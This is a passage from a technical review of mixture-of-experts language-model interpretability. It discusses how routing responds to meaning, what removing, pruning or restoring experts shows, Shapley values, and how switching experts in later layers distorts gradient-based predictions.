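Olson and colleagues find that meaning does affect routing. Their comparison of the same word in different senses covers six models, from DeepSeek-V2-Lite to the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Because the models run different numbers of experts, they correct the overlap for chance. If two tokens share $o$ of their $k$ experts out of $N$, the score is

$$\frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}$$

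which is 1 for identical sets and 0 on average for random ones. DeepSeek-R1 runs 8 of 256 routed experts, so random sets would share 0.25 on average, and two tokens that share five experts score 0.61.

A second experiment changes one word and keeps the rest of the sentence fixed. In "My last show was glorious!", the word "glorious" becomes either "splendid", a near-synonym, or "notable", which has a different meaning. In all six models, near-synonyms shared more experts with the original word than the other replacements did. Token identity can't easily explain this, because both kinds of replacement are different words from the original.

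The differences are consistent but small. Averaged over layers, they are around 0.06 at most, which in DeepSeek-R1 would be less than half an expert out of eight. The prompts also asked the model to define the word, so the word's meaning may matter more than it does in ordinary text.

Earlier work found less sensitivity to context. Arnold, Fietta and Yesilbas (2024), in *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context*, report that context influenced routing markedly less in decoder layers, which generate text, than in encoder layers, which read it. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick dispute similar findings for another early model, which they attribute to insufficient training. They show that gpt-oss-20b routes "apple" to largely the same experts in everyday text and in code at the first layer, but that the overlap is smaller in later layers. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language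 Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds that texts from the same domain share more neurons inside the experts than texts from different domains do. When the analysis included only words and symbols that occurred in all 18 groups of text, 74 to 91% of that difference remained.

These findings are compatible with the geometric view. By the middle layers, attention has added information about the surrounding words to a token's hidden state, so "carry" in "carry your camping gear" should have a different hidden state from "carries" in "sound carries well over water". The router can then respond to the difference in meaning without a special mechanism for it. It also responds to anything else that moves the hidden state in directions it reads, including the token itself, the style and the model's upcoming output. This would explain why Olson and colleagues find a reliable effect of meaning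 while Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick find that routing often doesn't follow a text's subject.

### What the view implies and what would count against it

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick conclude that expert specialisation is at least as hard to understand as the geometry of hidden states. It is more defensible to say that a description of routing must cover whatever varies in the directions that the router reads. Taken literally, the stronger conclusion doesn't follow from their argument, because a router that responded only to whether a token was code would be easy to describe, however obscure the rest of the hidden state was. Real routers also ignore most of the hidden state, as the split in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* shows. Labzin and colleagues found that the directions a router reads preserve its choices much better than a summary of the whole hidden state with the same number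 of dimensions.

Under this view, a single expert can still have a label. Each expert covers a region of hidden-state space, and a label works if that region matches a concept. The region need not match one, because an expert's score is a dot product that several unrelated features can each raise. This fits the mixed roles that Lasy and colleagues found. The view could also explain the standing committees that Wang and colleagues reported. Questions in different subjects share grammar and format, so their hidden states may share a component that always raises the same experts' scores.

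No experiment could refute the inequality for linear routers, but experiments could test the broader claims. If a short set of rules about words and topics predicted most routing decisions, in answers as well as prompts, that would count against the claim that routing is so hard to describe. The claim that specialisation comes from the hidden states would be weakened if researchers froze a model's hidden states, trained several routers on them with new experts, and got clearly different specialities each time. It would also count against the view if tokens grouped by expert path were more alike in meaning than equally small groups formed directly from the hidden states. Interventions that change only the routing instead test whether the choice of expert affects the output when the hidden state stays the same.

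## What removing one expert shows and what it misses

The simplest way to test whether a model needs an expert is to remove that expert and measure how much performance drops. The result is hard to interpret because it depends on what the other experts can do.

### Redundancy and interaction between two experts

Suppose a model answers a question correctly when its hidden state reaches 1 in a certain direction, and experts A and B both add to that direction. Either expert is enough if each adds 1, but both are necessary if each adds 0.5. The layer sums the experts' outputs in both cases, but the answer depends on whether the total reaches the threshold, so the effect of removing one expert depends on whether the other is still there.

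Let $D_A$ and $D_B$ be the accuracy lost when an experimenter removes A or B alone, and $D_{AB}$ the accuracy lost when both are gone. The interaction is the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects:

$$I = D_{AB} - (D_A + D_B)$$

| | $D_A$ | $D_B$ | $D_{AB}$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either expert is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| The model needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
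| Each expert handles half of the questions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

When either of two experts is enough, removing one doesn't change accuracy, and the full loss appears only when both are removed. When the model needs both, removing either one causes the full loss, so adding the two single effects counts that loss twice. The single effects add up to the joint effect only when the interaction between the experts is zero.

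The first two cases also show that an expert can be sufficient without being necessary (when either expert is enough) or necessary without being sufficient (when the model needs both). Removing an expert tests only whether it is necessary. *MoE Lens* kept one routed expert and dropped the other five, which is closer to a test of sufficiency.

Measuring the interaction between experts A and B takes four runs: the intact model, the model without A, without B, and without both. This takes little compute for one pair, but OLMoE has about 524,000 pairs of experts and Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 18.9 million. Most researchers therefore remove experts one at a time or choose a set in advance.

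### Whether usage statistics predict the damage

Engmann and colleagues compared the results of removing single experts with four statistics that developers use when pruning a model, which means permanently deleting experts to save memory. The statistics were how often an expert runs, the average length of its output, its average gate weight when it runs, and how much its activation varies. They tested each statistic on five layers in each of OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for a total of 60 combinations of statistic and layer.

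For each combination, they took 200 token positions from Wikipedia text. At each position, they silenced the active expert that ranked highest on the statistic and recorded the change in the loss, then did the same for the lowest-ranked active expert. If the statistic identified important experts, silencing the highest-ranked one should have raised the loss more. They measured the difference with Cohen's $d$, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. This value was below 0.23 in all 60 combinations, and no combination passed their test for a reliable effect.

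As a control, they ranked experts by gate weight at the token itself instead of by an average over many tokens. This ranking predicted the damage in OLMoE's last layer ($d$ = 0.231). They argue that the experiment was therefore sensitive enough to find a real effect, and that the usage statistics failed because they don't contain the information needed to predict the damage.

The contrast is weaker than it sounds. For the usage statistics, they required two significance tests to agree. They rejected a $d$ of 0.222 for activation variability in Qwen's last layer because the second test gave a p-value of 0.036, above the corrected threshold of 0.01. But the second test also missed that threshold in the control they accepted, with a p-value of 0.019. The two results have nearly the same effect size and confidence interval, so it is hard to count one as a signal and the other as noise.

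The small effects are also mostly positive (44 of the 60 in the tables, including 14 of the 15 for output length). The combinations within a model may not be independent, but this looks more like a weak relationship than none. Engmann and colleagues claim only that no statistic had a reliable effect, because with 200 positions every estimate has a margin of error of about 0.14 either way. A developer still couldn't use any of these statistics to tell which of a token's experts matters most.

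### Removing seven of eight experts

Engmann and colleagues then removed several experts at once from one layer of OLMoE, choosing those with the highest gate weights first. The table gives the average increase in loss over 500 positions, in nats (units of the natural logarithm).

| Experts removed | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
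| 2 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

In the tested layers from 0 to 9, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the loss by at most 0.083 nats, equivalent to multiplying the probability of the correct token by about 0.92. In layer 15, the last one, removing just two experts raised the loss by 0.155 nats, and removing seven raised it by 0.431, a factor of 0.65 in probability.

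The average effect hides large differences between tokens. With seven experts removed, the median increase in loss was below 0.02 nats in every tested layer, including the last. But for the worst-affected 5% of positions in layer 15, the loss rose by at least 2.6 nats, enough to divide the correct token's probability by about 14. A test that averages over ordinary text could easily miss an expert that matters for only a few tokens.

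Engmann and colleagues interpret the small losses in the early and middle layers as redundancy among the experts. The layer's experts may instead contribute little to that prediction. Silencing one expert moved the hidden state 41 times as far in layer 15 as in layer 0, so there was much less to lose by removing an early expert. Removing the eighth expert as well would help distinguish the two explanations. A large loss would mean that the last expert had been compensating for the removal of the others, while a small loss would mean that the layer's experts were dispensable at that position, whether or not they duplicated one another.

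Silencing an expert at only one token also limits the disruption. The same expert still runs at every other token, and attention can carry its output from those tokens to the current one. The other layers keep all their experts, although the change may alter which ones they select. A pruned model lacks this protection because the expert is missing at every position, usually along with many others.

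### Pruning half of the experts

The choice of pruning rule can matter a good deal when developers remove many experts throughout a model, even where single removals look harmless. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, compared five rules on three models of up to 122 billion parameters, deleting between 10% and 50% of the experts in every layer. Deleting the least-used experts gave the worst result in 43 of 54 conditions. Engmann and colleagues, who included how often an expert runs among the statistics they tested, suggest that pruning methods succeed because redundancy makes most selection rules interchangeable, but this doesn't seem to hold when many experts are removed.

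The rule that Tseng and colleagues propose, HOPE, considers pairs of experts. For experts $i$ and $j$, it averages the product of their weighted output lengths over the tokens for which both run:

$$F_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\, g_i \lVert E_i(u) \rVert \; g_j \lVert E_j(u) \rVert \,\bigr]$$

HOPE then deletes the set of experts with the smallest sum of all the $F_{ij}$, including each expert paired with itself. Suppose a developer has to delete two of three experts. A and B each contribute an output of length 1 and often run together, while C contributes an output of length 1.1 and never runs with either. A method that scores experts separately would delete A and B, because their outputs are the shortest. In HOPE, the sum for A and B is 1 + 1 + 2 × 1 = 4, because the pair counts twice, while the sum for A and C is 1 + 1.21 = 2.21.

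When half of the experts were removed, HOPE had an average rank of 1.58 among the five pruning rules. The next best, which is nearly the same rule without the pair terms, averaged 2.42. On a test of coding agents at high pruning rates, HOPE beat that rule in every comparison, by 2.8% on average. Its advantage was smaller when fewer experts were removed, as one would expect if the remaining experts can compensate for losing a few partners but not many.

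Still, $F_{ij}$ uses only the lengths of the experts' outputs, so it doesn't measure the interaction defined above. For outputs of given lengths, it is the same whether they reinforce each other or cancel, even though deleting two experts whose outputs cancel leaves the layer's sum unchanged. The results show that it helps to know which strong experts run together, but they don't show how far the damage from removing a pair exceeds the total damage from removing each expert alone.

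Removing a whole expert can also miss redundancy inside it. *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (2026) reports that in some experts, nearly 40% of the internal channels carry negligible information. Such an expert could be essential even though a developer could delete much of it.

### Removing one expert that the model chose itself

Athmaram and colleagues tested the effect of removing single experts linked to particular concepts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each concept, such as religion or clock times, they had already found the expert that the concept's words used most often at each layer. They then looked for prompts where the unmodified model selected one of these experts. They removed that expert at one layer and compared the damage with the damage from removing a matched expert outside the concept's path. Each concept had 64 fill-in-the-blank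 prompts.

The result was inconclusive. Removing the religion expert lowered the probability of religion words by 0.26 percentage points more than removing the control did, with a 95% interval from 0.62 points more to 0.04 points less. On the 42 prompts where the control also matched the expert in output size, the difference shrank to 0.09 points.

For clock times, the test could hardly have detected an effect, because the intact model already gave 99.98% of its probability to suitable tokens. If removing an expert cut the odds of a suitable token to a third, a starting probability of 50% would fall to 25%, but one of 99.98% would fall only to 99.94%. A second measure, the log-probability of the expected answer, didn't show a selective drop for clock times either.

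Athmaram and colleagues suggest that the model may compensate for one missing expert, and they propose removing whole paths next. Their data fit that explanation, but they would fit equally well if the expert never mattered for these prompts. Removing the expert together with its likely substitutes would distinguish the two explanations.

### Removing a set of experts chosen for one fact

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, removed about 20 experts together and found much larger effects. Because a model may answer the same question correctly in some languages and wrongly in others, they asked GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B obscure factual questions in up to 42 languages. They recorded each expert's average gate weight over the whole question and answer, then looked for experts with more weight in the languages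 where the model was right.

To filter out experts with more general functions, the researchers excluded the first and last few layers, left out experts that ranked among the most heavily used on many questions, and subtracted each expert's average weight in the language concerned. They selected at most 25 experts per question and removed them by lowering their router scores to the minimum in the layer, so other experts took their places. The table gives the percentage of previously correct answers that became wrong.

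| Experts removed | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those identified for the question | 48.0 | 35.5 |
| Those identified for a different question | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| The same number of random experts | 5.0 | 4.4 |

This is good evidence that the model often needs something in the set to answer that particular question. Experts chosen for a different question are a better control than random ones, because the same procedure picked them. But the procedure favours experts that carry a lot of weight when the model answers a given question, so the experts in each set were probably more active on their own question than on another. Removing equally active experts that the procedure didn't pick would show how much of the damage depends on the selection. The researchers also removed each set as a whole, so the results don't show whether the model needed all 20 experts or just two or three.

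In GLM-4.5-Air, removing even such a set eliminated the correct answer in every language for only 69 of 381 questions. Removal was much less effective on questions the model had originally answered correctly in more than 80% of languages. It also turned 3 to 4% of wrong answers into right ones, compared with about 2% from ordinary variation between runs. Bandarkar and colleagues infer that the model can sometimes reach an answer by another route, which may hide the importance of the removed experts.

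They also tried activating the identified experts in the languages where the model had failed, but this didn't help. They describe the experts as necessary but not sufficient, probably because the experts need information from earlier layers that is missing when the question is in those languages. However, this was a brief experiment that added a fixed amount to the experts' router scores, so a better way of activating them might still work. The whole approach also applies only to facts the model knows unreliably, which may be the easiest to disrupt.

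*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* selects the 10% of neurons in every layer that matter most for a domain, regardless of which experts they belong to. Removing the neurons selected for code reduced scores on two programming tests to at most 0.4% in all six models. Pruning the same number of neurons by another rule left the scores within five points of the original, but pruning rules are designed to pick neurons that matter little. The effect of removing a domain's neurons could come from many experts each losing only a few, and removing a single expert would not reproduce it.

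### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. In a model, an expert's Shapley value is the average rise in performance when it is added, taken over all orders of adding the experts one at a time, starting with none. This averages the expert's contribution over many combinations of other experts.

Suppose a model needs expert C and at least one of A and B to answer correctly. The experts can be added in six orders, and in each order the credit goes to the expert whose addition makes the answer correct. That expert is C in ABC, BAC, ACB and BCA, A in CAB, and B in CBA. The Shapley values are therefore 4/6 for C and 1/6 each for A and B. Removing one expert at a time would give 1 for C and 0 for both A and B, even though the model needs one of them.

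Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, estimated the Shapley values of all 256 experts in Mixtral. There are too many possible orders of the experts to try them all, so they sampled 1,000, which still took nearly nine days on one GPU. Their arithmetic test used addition and subtraction of seven-digit numbers and multiplication of four-digit numbers, with 30 problems of each kind and partial credit for correct digits.

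They then removed experts in order of their contribution to arithmetic and tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems on which it had scored about 65%. Removing the lowest-ranked expert raised the score slightly. Removing the lowest five cut it by about 4%, and removing the lowest 70, more than a quarter of the model's experts, cut it by only 14%. Removing a single high-ranking expert cut the score about as much as removing those 70, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero.

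The ranking carried over from plain arithmetic to word problems, which is a more demanding test than checking it on the same tasks. But the top 40 experts may not specialise in arithmetic, because removing experts that the whole model relies on would also bring the score to zero. Dixit and colleagues found that the early layers contributed in similar ways to arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. Testing the model on an unrelated task with the same 40 experts removed would show how much of the damage is specific to mathematics.

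Shapley values also don't show whether experts are redundant or depend on each other. In the two-expert example, A and B each get 0.5 when either one is enough, because whichever is added first gets all the credit. They also get 0.5 when the model needs both, because whichever is added last gets it. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual contributions can't show such dependencies and note that their method can also measure interactions between pairs, but they did not report any for Mixtral.

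### Restoring an expert in a damaged run

An experimenter can also damage the model's computation first and then repair one part of it. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, did this with simple facts. For the prompt "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", they measured how much higher the model scores "Virginia" than a wrong answer, "Milan". The experiment then has four steps:

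1. Run the prompt normally and save what each expert contributes at the last token.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens that name the subject, which lowers the advantage of the right answer.
3. In the noisy run, replace the output of one layer's experts with the saved output, and measure how much of the advantage returns.
4. In the layer that restores the most, repeat the test for one expert at a time by adding the difference between its normal and its noisy contribution.

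The experiment used 128 facts to choose the layer and expert and another 128 to test them. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring the output of the best layer, layer 44, raised the right answer's advantage by 0.90. Restoring expert 69 alone raised it by 0.46, about 51% as much. Restoring other experts active in the same layer raised it far less, and using expert 69's contribution from a different fact did not raise it at all. The effect therefore depended on what the expert had computed for that fact.

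The noise had lowered the right answer's advantage by about 5.7, so layer 44 recovered only 16% of the loss and expert 69 only 8%. The right answer never became the model's top prediction. Expert 69 restored 0.46 more than an active expert with a similar gate weight. Part of that lead came from the size of its output, because the lead fell to 0.19 when Lu and colleagues scaled both contributions to the same length. The benefit was large for facts about countries, headquarters and places of work, and close to zero for musical or literary genres, although each type of fact had only five to seven examples. Expert 69 may therefore help with places more than with facts in general.

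In Mixtral, the best layer was 19, where the chosen expert restored less on average than the other active expert. The two selected experts together restored nearly all of the layer's effect, and more than other pairs did on average. But Mixtral runs only two experts per token, so restoring both restores nearly the whole layer, and the result doesn't show that the pair interacts. A single expert could also have been decisive for each fact, with a different expert for different facts. Lu and colleagues say that their results don't establish an effect beyond the sum of the two contributions.

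Restoring an expert can reveal a contribution that removing it would miss. In the two-expert example, suppose the noise wipes out the contributions of both A and B:

| | Removing A from the intact model | Restoring A in the damaged model |
|---|---|---|
| Either expert is enough | No effect | Full effect |
| The model needs both | Full effect | No effect |

If another expert could substitute for expert 69, removing expert 69 might change little. Restoring it could still help, because the noise had damaged the substitute too. If the model needs two experts together, restoring only one would have no visible effect. Lu and colleagues measured only restoration, so it is unclear whether Qwen3 would lose any of these facts without expert 69.

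Restoring an expert's saved output in a noisy run doesn't show where the model stores a fact either. In the normal run, the expert computes that output from a hidden state that earlier layers produced from an undamaged prompt. The output may carry information from those layers, and adding it to the noisy run would bring that information back even if the expert's own weights contained none of it. The test also keeps the gate weights from each run fixed, so it doesn't show how the router would respond.

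### When a single-expert test is enough

If removing one expert has little effect, the model can do without it at that position while the rest of the model is intact. The effect understates the expert's contribution if a substitute takes over, if the expert matters for only a few tokens, or if the model is so confident that the measure can't change much. A small effect is evidence that the expert is unimportant only if the experimenter has ruled out these possibilities, for instance by also removing the likely substitutes and checking the worst-affected tokens.

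Adding up the results of single tests overstates their combined effect when the effects depend on each other. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, suppressing any one layer's standing committee lowered accuracy by at least 20 percentage points, so any two of these losses add up to more than the 39 points the model had. Each committee may have been necessary, but these losses can't be shares of the model's performance.

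Removing one expert is enough to show that the model needs it if the removal does severe damage and removing comparable experts does not. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found such an expert in Mixtral. Removing expert 3 in layer 1 lowered the average score on nine benchmarks from 67.8% to 49.4%, while removing a random expert left it at 67.8%. Removing a random expert is a more convincing control in Mixtral than in models with many small experts, because an average Mixtral expert runs for a quarter of all tokens. Using Shapley analysis, Dixit and colleagues singled out what is apparently the same expert. They also found that performance barely changed when they removed the other seven experts in its layer, so this expert is close to sufficient for the layer's work as well as necessary.

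Su and colleagues found equally critical experts in other models, but they removed several at once in those tests. Removing three of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 6,144 experts lowered its GSM8K score from 89.6% to 42.4%. Removing ten of DeepSeek-R1's more than 15,000 experts lowered its score on a harder mathematics test from 97.6% to 4.0%.

These experts write extremely large values into the hidden states of a few tokens. Those tokens become attention sinks, which attract much of the attention regardless of their meaning, so removing the experts disrupts attention throughout the text. Testing the experts at a single ordinary position could miss this entirely, because their most important effects are at other tokens. Removing them everywhere clearly shows that the model needs them, but a researcher who looked only at the mathematics scores would wrongly conclude that they specialize in mathematics.

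## How one layer's experts affect the choices of later layers

Removing or replacing an expert changes the hidden state that every later layer receives. Routers in those layers use this hidden state to score their experts, so some may select different ones. The measured effect of the edit therefore includes both the direct effect of changing the expert's output and the effect of any changes in later expert selection.

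### How a small edit can make the output jump

Top-$k$ selection can turn a gradual change in router scores into an abrupt change in the output. Suppose the first number in a model's final hidden state measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer. Replacing expert A with expert B in layer 1 changes the hidden state entering layer 2's experts from (0.8, 1) to (1.2, 1). Layer 2 runs only the expert with the higher router score, with a gate weight of 1. Expert C has router weights (0, 1) and adds (0.5, 0) to the hidden state, while expert D has router weights (1, 0) and adds (−1, 0). With A, C scores 1 and D scores 0.8, so layer 2 runs C and the first number ends at 1.3. With B, D's score rises to 1.2, so layer 2 runs D and the first number ends at 0.2.

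| Expert in layer 1 | Score of C | Score of D | Expert that runs in layer 2 | Final preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | C | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 |
| B | 1 | 1.2 | D | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 |

The replacement lowers the preference by 1.1, but an estimate from the derivative would be a rise of 0.4, because raising the first number while C is running raises the preference by the same amount. The derivative does not account for the switch from C to D, which happens when the first number passes 1 and lowers the preference from 1.5 to 0.

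Taking derivatives at more points wouldn't help, because the slope is the same before and after the switch. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, state this in general terms. Let $f(t)$ be the output as the edit goes gradually from absent ($t = 0$) to complete ($t = 1$), with experts switching at the points $\tau_j$. Then

$$f(1) - f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt + \sum_j \left[ f(\tau_j^+) - f(\tau_j^-) \right]$$

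where $f(\tau_j^-)$ and $f(\tau_j^+)$ are the outputs just before and just after a switch. Adding up derivatives at more and more points gives the integral but never the jumps.

At a switching point, where the router replaces one expert with another, the two experts have equal scores and therefore equal gate weights. The layer's output jumps by that weight times the difference between the experts' outputs. In a model that runs eight experts with weights adding up to one, the lowest-ranked expert has a weight of at most 1/8, so a single jump is often small. But even a small jump can change which experts later layers choose.

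### Predicting the effect of replacing an expert

Xu and colleagues tested how much these switches matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B, which run 8 of 256 and 8 of 128 routed experts per layer, respectively. They used 158 multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks. They chose three layers and, at the last token of each question, replaced one active expert with a high-scoring inactive one in one, two or all three of them. All other layers selected their experts as usual. They then measured how much this changed the gap between the logits (the scores before the softmax) of the reference answer and its strongest competitor.

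Researchers often predict such effects because a model has too many possible edits to test them all. The simplest prediction uses the derivative at the start of the path. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds half of the second derivative to account for curvature. Xu and colleagues' main baseline does this at five points along the path and recomputes the routing at each one.

Their own predictor adds an estimate of what later switches do:

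1. Run the unmodified prompt. Record the router scores and the experts' outputs, including those of experts that were not selected. Also record the derivatives that link each layer's expert outputs to later router scores and to the answer gap.
2. Go through the layers in order. At each layer $s$, let $r_s$ be the list of original router scores, $d_s$ the predicted change in them, and $g_s$ the function that turns scores into gate weights, with zeros for experts that don't run. Compute the change in gate weights that a derivative would miss:

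$$q_s = g_s(r_s + d_s) - g_s(r_s) - L_s d_s$$

$L_s$ is the derivative of $g_s$ at the original scores. At an edited layer, $g_s$ uses the experts the experimenter chose, so $q_s$ can be nonzero even if the scores have not changed.

3. Pass each $q_s$ on to the later routers and to the answer gap, using the recorded outputs and derivatives:

$$d_t = \sum_{s<t} H_{ts}\, q_s, \qquad S = \sum_s R_s\, q_s$$

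The matrix $H_{ts}$ gives the effect on the scores at layer $t$, and $R_s$ gives the effect on the answer gap.

4. Compute $S$ once with the later layers free to choose new experts and once with their original experts fixed. Add the difference to the one-step prediction with curvature:

$$\hat\Delta = \hat\Delta_{\text{smooth}} + S_{\text{free}} - S_{\text{fixed}}$$

In the two-layer example, the smooth prediction is +0.4. The predicted score of D rises to 1.2, so D replaces C, which gives $S_{\text{free}} = -1.1$ and $S_{\text{fixed}} = 0.4$. The final prediction is −1.1, which is exactly right here because C and D always add the same vectors. In a real model, an expert's output depends on its input, so outputs recorded in the original run become less accurate as the edit gets larger.

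The table gives the average error in logits. The error from predicting no change is also the average size of the effects.

| Model and questions | Predicting no change | Five-step baseline | Xu and colleagues' predictor | Reduction from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, MMLU-Pro | 0.1223 | 0.0626 | 0.0250 | 60% |
| Qwen3.6, SuperGPQA | 0.0990 | 0.0500 | 0.0185 | 63% |
| Qwen3.6, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.0768 | 0.0327 | 0.0125 | 62% |
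| Gemma4, MMLU-Pro | 0.3001 | 0.1144 | 0.0602 | 47% |
| Gemma4, SuperGPQA | 0.2264 | 0.0722 | 0.0412 | 43% |
| Gemma4, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.2757 | 0.0653 | 0.0507 | 22% |

The predictor was more accurate in all six cases, without being fitted to measured effects. The gain is least certain in the last row, where it is only about one and a half times its standard error. These results come from running the models with 32-bit numbers. In earlier tests on MMLU-Pro with the usual 16-bit format, the predictor reduced the error by only 6% for Qwen3.6 and 14% for Gemma4.

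### Finding the combinations that matter most

Xu and colleagues also tested whether better predictions would help researchers choose which edits to examine. For 24 questions, each method ranked 32 combinations of two or three replacements by the size of their predicted effects. In Qwen3.6, the new predictor's top five included 79.2% of the true top five, compared with 63.3% for the five-step baseline and about 16% for random choice. In Gemma4, the figures were 83.3% and 78.3%, but that difference is about as large as its standard error.

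The experiment also measures how much replaced experts interact, using the average size of the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects. This was 0.048 in Qwen3.6, about 45% of the average joint effect of 0.108, and 0.091 in Gemma4, about 23% of the average joint effect of 0.401.

The measurement for each single replacement already included the expert switches it caused in later layers. But two replacements may together cause a switch that neither would cause alone, and single tests would miss it. For example, if an inactive expert's score is 0.2 points too low for it to be selected, and each replacement raises that score by 0.15, the expert is selected only when both replacements are made.

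Running the edited models is still faster than predicting what they will do. Running all 32 combinations for a question took about two seconds, while the main steps of the prediction took 112 seconds for Qwen3.6 and 80 for Gemma4. For now, the predictor is more useful for explaining where the baseline goes wrong than for saving computation.

### Holding the later experts fixed

To test directly whether switching experts caused the baseline's errors, Xu and colleagues repeated the edits in the real models but made the later layers keep their original experts. Everything else could still change, including those experts' gate weights.

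| | Qwen3.6, free choice | Qwen3.6, experts fixed | Gemma4, free choice | Gemma4, experts fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of the effect | 0.1078 | 0.0983 | 0.4007 | 0.3718 |
| Error of the five-step baseline | 0.0553 | 0.0002 | 0.1215 | 0.0014 |

With the later experts fixed, a replacement could change only the hidden state and the weights of experts that were already running. The baseline's prediction error almost disappeared, while the average effect kept 91% of its size in Qwen3.6 and 93% in Gemma4. Switching therefore explains nearly all of the error but not most of the average effect. This fits Engmann and colleagues' finding in OLMoE that removing experts did the most damage in the last layer, which has no routers after it.

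Increasing the number of points from five to twenty hardly reduced the error. On a subset of eight combinations per question, it stayed at 0.057 in Qwen3.6 and fell only from 0.115 to 0.113 in Gemma4. The formula predicts this if the missing part consists of jumps.

Expert switching in later layers changes the effects of individual replacements more than it changes the average effect. Suppose two replacements each raise the answer gap by 0.10 with the later experts fixed, and switching adds 0.05 to one effect and subtracts 0.04 from the other. These changes nearly cancel, so the average with free choice is 0.105, and fixing the experts retains 95% of it. In the experiment, fixing the later experts changed each effect by an average of 0.058 in Qwen3.6 and 0.123 in Gemma4, which is 54% and 31% of the average effect with free choice. Xu and colleagues warn against reading the 91% and 93% of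 the average effect retained with fixed experts as the share that doesn't pass through routing.

In Qwen3.6, at least one later layer changed its expert set in 91.5% of the combinations, and an average of 3.2 layers changed. In Gemma4, the figures were 83.5% and 2.3 layers. All the edits were at layers 27, 31 and 35 in Qwen3.6 and layers 17, 21 and 25 in Gemma4. The effect of an edit near the start of the model would pass through more routers and might cause more changes.

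Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, found a similar problem when applying Integrated Gradients to OLMoE. This method scores each input token by adding up derivatives along a path from a blank input to the real one. The scores should add up to the total change in the output, but they were far off when the model recomputed its routing along the path. Holding the routing fixed substantially reduced the discrepancy.

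### Attributing a router's scores to earlier components

Replacing experts shows that one layer can affect another, but each experiment covers only a few edits. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, instead divide a router's scores among everything that came before it. This is possible because each layer adds its output to the hidden state, and the router is linear. The score of expert $i$ at layer $\ell$ is

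$$r_i = \frac{1}{\rho}\, w_i \cdot \left( e + \sum_{c \le \ell} a_c + \sum_{c < \ell} m_c \right)$$

where $e$ is the token's initial embedding, $a_c$ is the output of attention in layer $c$, and $m_c$ is the combined output of that layer's experts. The normalisation step divides by $\rho$, the overall size of the hidden state, and also applies a learned scaling, which the formula leaves out. Li and colleagues use the same $\rho$ for every component, so the contributions add up to the actual score.

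They measure a component's influence by the variance of its contributions to the experts' scores. A component that adds the same amount to every score has zero variance and can't affect which experts run. The four-expert example from the start of the report illustrates this, with normalisation left out. Its hidden state was (1, 2), which here is the sum of (1, 0) from the embedding and (0, 2) from an earlier expert layer.

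| Contribution to the score of | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding (1, 0) | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.17 |
| Earlier expert layer (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2.00 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 1.17 |

The expert layer has the larger variance. Without its contribution, experts 1 and 4 would run instead of experts 1 and 2.

Li and colleagues applied this method to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral, using thousands of web texts, each cut to 32 tokens. The embedding strongly influenced the first two routers in OLMoE, but its influence then fell quickly. Expert layers usually had more influence than attention layers, except on the first four routers. Attention mainly affected routers in the same layer or nearby. Li and colleagues suggest that expert layers have more influence because their outputs are larger, although they found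 that a large output doesn't always have a high variance.

### Experts with long-lasting influence

OLMoE's expert layers 1 and 4 had an unusually high influence on many later routers. Li and colleagues call this entanglement and describe it as a correlation between activity in one expert layer and in later ones. Their main evidence is the variance of the contributions, which does not directly measure whether particular experts tend to run together.

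Most of the influence of these two layers came from one expert in each. The table shows how the influence of some prominent experts varied across the later layers.

| Model | Expert | Influence on later routers |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Expert 9 in layer 1 | Peaks around layer 6 and again near layer 10, then falls |
| OLMoE | Expert 14 in layer 4 | Follows a similar pattern |
| OLMoE | Expert 30 in layer 2 | Rises steadily to the last layer |
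| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Expert 68 in layer 1 | Strong, but mainly in the next layer |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Expert 92 in layer 2 | Strongest of all experts throughout the later layers |

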